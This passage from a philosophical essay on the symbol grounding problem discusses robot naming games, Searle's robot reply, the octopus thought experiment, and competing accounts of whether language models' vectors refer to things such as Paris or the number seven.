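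His main evidence was a later version of the game, in which robots named colour samples on a table. An agent added a new colour category whenever it could not tell the chosen sample from the others, and later adjusted the category's boundaries. Twenty agents came to succeed almost every time, using no words supplied by people. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without talking, also learned to do so, but their categories varied much more between agents.

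Searle argued that a mind's ability to have thoughts about things depends on the biochemistry of the brain. Steels replies that it depends on how a system is organised. He points out that nobody explains money by the metal in the coins, and that the economy kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the Deutschmark.

Steels limits the claim to words that perception could ground, which excludes words such as "serendipity". In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thinks the step most in need of research is the one from symbols tied to things to symbols related to one another, as when "horse" and "stripes" are combined to give "zebra". Naming colour samples does not require this step.

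### A test that allows no ready-made meanings

In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a stricter standard, which they call the *zero semantical commitment condition*. It has three parts:

- Nobody may build meanings into the agent.
- Nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside.
- The agent may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, memory and the ability to compute.

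They applied this test to eight proposals, and none passed. Harnad's failed because someone has to choose the training examples for his neural networks, or else build in biases and check whether the resulting groups make sense.

One of the eight was Paul Vogt's guessing game, which is closely related to Steels's. Taddeo and Floridi object that the game only lets robots share symbols that are already grounded. They say that if people are trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, adding more learners with the same dictionary would not help any of them. That comparison seems unfair to the Talking Heads, because the people with the dictionary see only characters, while the agents' categories depend on what is on the board.

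The test raises a better objection if we ask where each part of the experiment came from.

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Cameras and channels | Engineers |
| Rule for dividing channels | Engineers |
| Which divisions to make | Agents, in response to the scenes |
| Shapes on the board | Experimenters |
| Words | Agents and some visitors |
| Pairing of words with categories | Agents, through repeated games |
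| Measure of success | Engineers |

The visitors' words break the second rule, but the colour game worked without any. The cameras seem harmless, since the third rule allows sensors.

It is less clear whether the rules allow the channels. Another of the eight proposals was a robot that recorded its distance from an object at regular intervals and grouped the resulting curves into patterns such as "chase" and "escape". Taddeo and Floridi rejected it because the programmer had supplied the axes of distance and time. They would presumably object to horizontal and vertical position for the same reason. But every sense organ responds to some features and not others, so if that objection holds, it is hard to see what kind of sensor the third rule could allow.

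The clearest violation of the zero semantic commitment condition is the measure of success, because Steels's team decided that pointing to the right shape should raise a score. Taddeo and Floridi rejected a different system because its programmer had set its goals, rewards and punishments.

### Can anything without goals mean something?

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) agrees that Steels's robots break the rule, and asks for whom their games count as a success. But he argues that nothing could satisfy the rule. A symbol has meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use it, and for a system without goals nothing is better or worse than anything else. Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution, in which a simple robot's internal states get their first meanings from the actions they go with, regardless of the actions' purpose. Müller replies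 that without goals this robot is no different from a sunflower turning towards the sun, and Taddeo and Floridi themselves say that the sunflower's turning has no meaning.

He concludes that people have used one name for at least five problems:

1. If thinking is computing with symbols, we need grounded symbols before it can start.
2. We want a system without any goals to produce meaningful symbols.
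3. We want to find the settings that make a machine link words to the right kinds of object.
4. We want to understand how a species could come to have meaningful symbols.
5. We want to build a system with meaning out of a computer, sensors and motors.

Müller thinks that only the last two can be solved, though not by philosophers. He also separates an easy problem from a hard one, as Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do. The hard one is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning, which Müller takes to include the experience of understanding. Steels was working on the easy problem, which Müller considers the only urgent one.

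The fourth problem shows how strict the test is. Animals would fail it too, because they inherit their senses and many of their goals. A fruit fly, for example, inherits its compass and the cells that steer by it. Taddeo and Floridi reject artificial evolution because a programmer chooses the environment and decides what counts as fitness. They could add that natural selection has no programmer, so no one with meanings of their own supplied the fly's goals. This would satisfy the rule against outside help, but the fly's goals would still be built in.

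A more promising difference is that an animal has something at stake, while an agent that keeps failing only loses points. Müller mentions a similar objection by Ezequiel Di Paolo, that such robots have no precarious life to maintain. This may explain why errors matter to an animal and not to an agent, but it gives us no reason to doubt that "gorewa" picks out shapes at the top of the board.

### Wanting to refer

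Müller (2009), in *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, had earlier given a reason to think that a computer could not even begin to ground its symbols. The word "gold" has causal connections to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. He argues that speakers must want to refer to the metal in order to single it out, and that this desire is already about something. A computer that starts with meaningless symbols has no such desire, and one that starts with meaningful symbols must have had their meanings built in.

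The Talking Heads are a partial counterexample. "Lu" could at first have meant "low" or "left", and failed rounds narrowed down its meaning without any agent wanting to refer to anything. But the rules of the game partly filled the role that Müller gives to desire, because they made success depend on the shape on the board rather than on the camera or the lighting, which also affected the image. So a system may not need a desire to refer, but it does seem to need something that determines which of a symbol's many causes the symbol refers to.

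### Robots that learn from people

Many newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically train these models on pictures and text made by people, and on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Such a robot falls further short of Taddeo and Floridi's test than the Talking Heads did, and it would not solve the symbol grounding problem by Steels's 2008 standard.

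But if the robot can fetch a kind of cup it has never encountered, its word "cup" is connected to cups at least as well as "wogglesplat" was to the left side of a whiteboard. Where a system got its words is therefore a separate question from whether they are now connected to things. People also learn nearly all their words from others, and we don't conclude that the words mean nothing to them.

### Does a camera only add more symbols?

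Searle would deny that sensors help in either case. According to the *robot reply* to his Chinese room argument, the program would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that he could still do the program's work by hand. Some of the characters he received would now come from a camera and some of those he handed back would drive motors, but he would only be matching shapes, as before. He added that people who make this reply give up the claim he was attacking, that thinking is just a matter of manipulating symbols.

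Searle is right about that concession, and Harnad and Steels would accept it. The rest of his answer is weaker because, like his answer to the systems reply, it concerns only the person inside, while grounding depends on how the whole robot uses the characters. If a character comes in only when the camera faces a hamburger, and makes the robot's hand move to it, the character has a connection to an object, which no entry in Harnad's dictionary has.

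Lerchner makes a related argument against conscious robots, which Bishop and Nasuto set out in three stages. First, sensors turn light or pressure into continuous voltages, and a converter that someone has calibrated turns these into numbers. Second, the controller computes with the numbers. Third, motors turn its output into physical force. The controller only receives numbers, so on this view it is as cut off from the world as Searle in his room.

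But a brain is in the same position. Light stops at the retina, and the rest of the brain receives only nerve impulses. People can still see the world, so converting light into another kind of signal doesn't by itself cut a controller off from it.

The remaining difference is that an engineer calibrated the robot's converter, while evolution and experience calibrated the eye. But the engineer's choice of numbers does not settle which shapes a word refers to. Suppose an engineer had reversed one agent's horizontal channel before its first game, so that 0.35 came out as 0.65, without changing how the agent pointed. The agent would have formed the category "above 0.5" for shapes on the left, attached "wogglesplat" to it, and pointed to the same shapes as the other agents.

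If the engineer reversed the channel after the agent had learned the word, the agent would point to the wrong side of the board until it relearned the word.

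## The words of a language model

The agents in the Talking Heads experiment had cameras, so the shapes on the board could affect which words they used. A language model trained only on text receives only tokens, and training adjusts its connections until it predicts the next token well. Many current models also take images, but the dispute about whether a model's words mean anything began with text-only models.

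### An octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

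The octopus can handle small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went, the octopus can reply with something encouraging, but it does not know what coconuts are. Finally, the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to send.

Their argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning, which Rhee (2026) summarises in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. *Form* is anything observable about language, such as marks or sounds. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has received only form, so it cannot learn meaning, and Bender and Koller concluded the same about a model trained on text.

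Their prediction about behaviour has not held up for language models, which now give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. A defender can reply that the internet contains far more text about both than two islanders would ever type. If so, the octopus may have failed because it had too few messages, not because it had never seen a coconut. Good advice also doesn't settle whether the model's word "coconut" is about coconuts.

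### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad's problem was about symbols, but language models compute with vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether those vectors can be about anything beyond text without an outside interpreter. They found that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections, which the word "Paris" can illustrate.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "Paris" to |
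|---|---|
| Referential | The city itself |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights and sounds of the city |
| Relational | Other words, such as "France" and "capital" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, once both have agreed that they mean the city in France and not the one in Texas |
| Epistemic | An entry about Paris in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another without explaining how the second is about anything. For instance, a mental picture can ground the words "Eiffel Tower" only if the picture is itself about the tower. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

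They therefore also reject Harnad's solution, because they take it to connect words with sensory representations. That seems a little unfair, because in his account the sensory representations come from the objects themselves. According to Rhee, the final version of their paper recognises a second kind of sensorimotor grounding, direct contact between sensors and the world, but denies that referential grounding requires it.

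### Causes and a function

That final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from teleosemantics, the approach that Millikan applied to the honeybee's dance.

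The first condition is easy to meet. Paris affects the people who live there or visit, they write about it, and their writing shapes the model. The chain is long, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success depends on the text, not on what the city is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière identify *preference tuning* as a better source of functions. After *pretraining*, the initial training on text, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Suppose the judges always prefer the more accurate answer. If someone asks which river runs through Paris, they prefer "the Seine" to "the Thames" because of where the rivers are. Tuning preserves the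 internal states that help produce such answers because those states carry information about the city, and carrying it becomes their function. The model need not always be right, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

But judges can reward only what they believe is accurate. If they all shared a mistake about Paris, tuning would reinforce it, so the states' function may be to track what judges believe rather than what is true. The tethered fly raised a similar difficulty, because its bump could represent either the fly's own rotation or the angle to a landmark. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That reply is reasonable for rivers, because judges are nearly always right about them. The difference is harder to dismiss on subjects where judges are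 often wrong, because there the two descriptions predict different answers.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that tuning is marginal and doesn't explain why language models are impressive, so it would be odd if tuning determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content and being impressive are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system could produce impressive results without any. In a blog post about the published paper, they add that tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

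They also accept a strange consequence of relying on history. Suppose someone sets a new model's connection strengths at random and they happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers, yet the random one's states would be about nothing, since no process selected them for any job. No test of behaviour could reveal this difference. That is hard to accept for anyone who wants content to explain what a system does, although a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history.

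### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether pretraining is enough. They argue that people can describe any situation in many ways, so there are far more possible sentences than situations. A model could try to memorise the sentences, but it can predict what comes next more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Training would then favour states that carry information about the situation.

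Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It was never given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found directions in its internal state that indicate whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. When they edited this state to change a piece from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

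This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the position, but it is less clear that the position is part of the world outside the text. A program generated most of the games, so there was usually no physical board, and the list of moves completely determines the position. Othello-GPT is therefore more like the networks that learned arithmetic than like a model that has read about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games, unlike ordinary text, have fixed rules, and they expect pretraining to provide such functions only in limited domains.

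On their account, adding a camera or a body does not automatically help. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which does not clearly give its states any function beyond matching. SayCan used a language model to break a robot's instructions into steps, but nobody trained the model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the body added nothing to what the model's words were about. Such training could add something.

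### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded. People connect the word "snow" with snow by seeing and handling it, and they make claims that others can ask them to justify. A model only processes the text that people have written.

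Floridi and colleagues explain the difference with a principle from the logician Alfred Tarski. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is true if and only if Paris is the capital of France. The first half of that statement mentions a sentence, and the second half is about a city. People can move from one to the other, but on this view a model learns only that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital. Even if one of the model's states tracks something about Paris, as Coelho Mollo and Millière claim, the tracking depends on connections that human authors made.

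People also learn about many things from other people's words. Floridi and colleagues accept that an author can be connected to Paris by reading reliable historical documents, so learning from text is not enough to rule out such a connection for a model. The remaining differences are that people have perceived at least some things for themselves and are accountable for what they claim.

Harnad relies on the first difference. In his recent writing on language models, he distinguishes direct grounding, which requires senses and movement, from indirect grounding through words, as with "zebra". A language model has no directly grounded words to start from, so adding more text gives it only more ungrounded words. People who read the model's answers ground them in their own experience. Harnad thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière missed this point.

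They could reply that he has not shown why some of a system's words must be grounded directly. On their view, a state can get its content from other people's thoughts and then need no interpreter. They concede that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on other people's experience. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

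A photocopied street plan is still a plan of the town, although the copier has had no contact with the town, but only for someone who reads it. A language model's states differ from the photocopy because later layers of the model use them, as the fly's steering cells use its compass, so the model contains at least a consumer of those states. If it didn't, Floridi and colleagues would be right. The two sides disagree about whether that consumer has a function that involves the city, and not just text about the city.

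### Words that occur together

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, require much less for grounding. When people describe a hike, they tend to use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter mountains, trails and campsites together. The pattern of experience therefore causes the pattern of words, which a model's vectors preserve. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a model's words need no grounding beyond the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way. They offer this as a sketch, not a full theory.

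Their evidence is that vectors learned separately from text, images, sounds and brain recordings often have similar geometry, as in the attempts to match vectors without paired examples. They also use this similarity to answer Bender and Koller. If the octopus had a camera, it could learn vectors for images, look for a transformation that matches them with its word vectors, and eventually produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. This is a good reply to the claim that text contains nothing that could help link the word "coconut" to coconuts. But the octopus still needs the camera to connect its words to the world, so the example does not show that text alone would be enough.

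Co-occurrence is also an imprecise guide to what words refer to. "Hot" and "cold" often appear together, though few things are both. "Eiffel Tower" is one of the phrases that appear most reliably with "Paris", but this pattern alone doesn't explain why "Paris" refers to the city rather than the tower. The phrase "caused in the right way" has to exclude such mistakes, but Ramidi and Scharp leave most of its meaning unspecified.

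### Reference by degrees

Rhee doubts that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. Since we cannot observe other people's thoughts directly, we judge whether they mean Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls the collection of descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and social uses a *referential profile*. A model's profile of Paris cannot include the smell of the Métro, as a person's might, but it can include much of what people have written about the city, stored as numerical relations among the model's vectors. Rhee concludes that models may have a limited form of reference that derives from human language.

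This fits the fact that people also vary in how much they know about what they refer to. But a profile is better as evidence of reference than as an explanation of it. Someone could know a lot about Atlantis and almost nothing about a village in Peru, yet only the village exists to be referred to. Rhee therefore also needs the causal chains that other philosophers emphasise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, for example, argue that the words in a model's training text have a history of referring to things, and that the model's words can inherit that reference just as a student's can. If they are right, the word "Paris" in a model's output refers to the city, but it doesn't follow that any state inside the model does.

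### "Paris" and "seven"

Philosophers have worked out these accounts mainly for words like "Paris". Applying them to "seven" reveals further differences.

| Account | "Paris" in a text-only model | "Seven" in a text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | About the city, if tuning rewarded accuracy | Harder to say, because the number causes nothing |
| Floridi and colleagues | Borrowed from people who know the city | Borrowed from people who count and calculate |
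| Harnad | Not grounded | Not grounded, because the model has never counted objects |
| Ramidi and Scharp | Grounded | Grounded, whether or not it is about anything in the world |
| Rhee | Partial, with no sights or memories of the city | Partial, but with less missing |

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, text can carry information about groups of seven things, and tuning can reward correct sums, but the number itself still has no effects. They could extend their exception for "and" to number words, since much of what "seven" means comes from its relations to other numbers. They would then rely on shared structure as well as causal history.

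Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments support that extension, because they showed that language models use their number states to add, and adding is a large part of what people do with numbers. The models do nothing comparable with Paris, which people visit and govern. If content depends on using a shared structure, there is therefore a stronger case that a text-only model represents seven than that it represents Paris, even though Paris, unlike seven, has causes and effects.

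### Wrong about the world

Suppose a novel places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. A language model that completes a sentence from the novel with "Berlin" has predicted the next word correctly, but the same answer would be false if a tourist asked where the tower is. A theory that the model represents the tower should explain why the answer to the tourist is a mistake about the world and not merely an unlikely word.

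Coelho Mollo and Millière can explain this for a tuned model, because tuning selected its states for helping to produce accurate answers, and here those states have failed to do so. For a model with only pretraining, the answer depends on whether its states have acquired any function besides prediction. Othello-GPT doesn't help to decide this, because its errors about the board tend to occur together with errors in prediction. If its state marks a piece as "mine" when it is "yours", it will tend to predict illegal moves.

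Floridi and colleagues say that a model *hallucinates* if its answer includes a claim that a well-informed person could not draw from reliable sources. If someone asks what photosynthesis requires, "light and carbon dioxide" is not a hallucination, although it omits water, but "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is. A true claim with no support is also a hallucination under this definition, while a false claim that all the reliable sources share is not. On their account, the reader supplies the meaning of the answer, so the model has no view of its own that could be mistaken, which also follows from Harnad's position.

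On Ramidi and Scharp's account, "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is false because its words refer to the tower and the city. But this does not make any state of the model wrong, since the vectors might reflect exactly how people write. Rhee counts accepting corrections as part of a profile, so a model that withdraws "Berlin" when the tourist objects would show some sign of referring to the tower. But if it also withdrew "Paris" when somebody objected, it would only be agreeing with people. Of these accounts, the one that relies on function gives the clearest sense in which the model itself could be wrong about the world, but only if tuning selected for accuracy rather than the judges' approval.

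### Content without understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything or are conscious. They point out that some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. In a comment on their blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading depends on temperature, yet the thermometer does not understand temperature. That is true, but it does not count against their view, because they do not claim that models understand.

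Some of the other arguments also concern more than content. Bender and Koller asked about communicative intentions, but a vector could be about coconuts even if the model did not intend to tell anyone about them. Floridi and colleagues' point about answering for one's claims concerns responsibility. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) goes further than Coelho Mollo and Millière and argues that language models really understand language. He also reports the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's view that understanding can be unconscious. If so, evidence of understanding would not be evidence of experience.

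Even if a model's states have content, that content may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model could track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but that people have no word for. A state that researchers label "Paris" might respond to any city that travel writers describe in a certain way. The label would then be wrong, and researchers would need to test the state on unfamiliar cities to find out. Many models now work inside larger systems that search the web, store notes and run programs. When such a system books a train to Paris, it is unclear whether the state that represents the city belongs to the language model or to the whole system.
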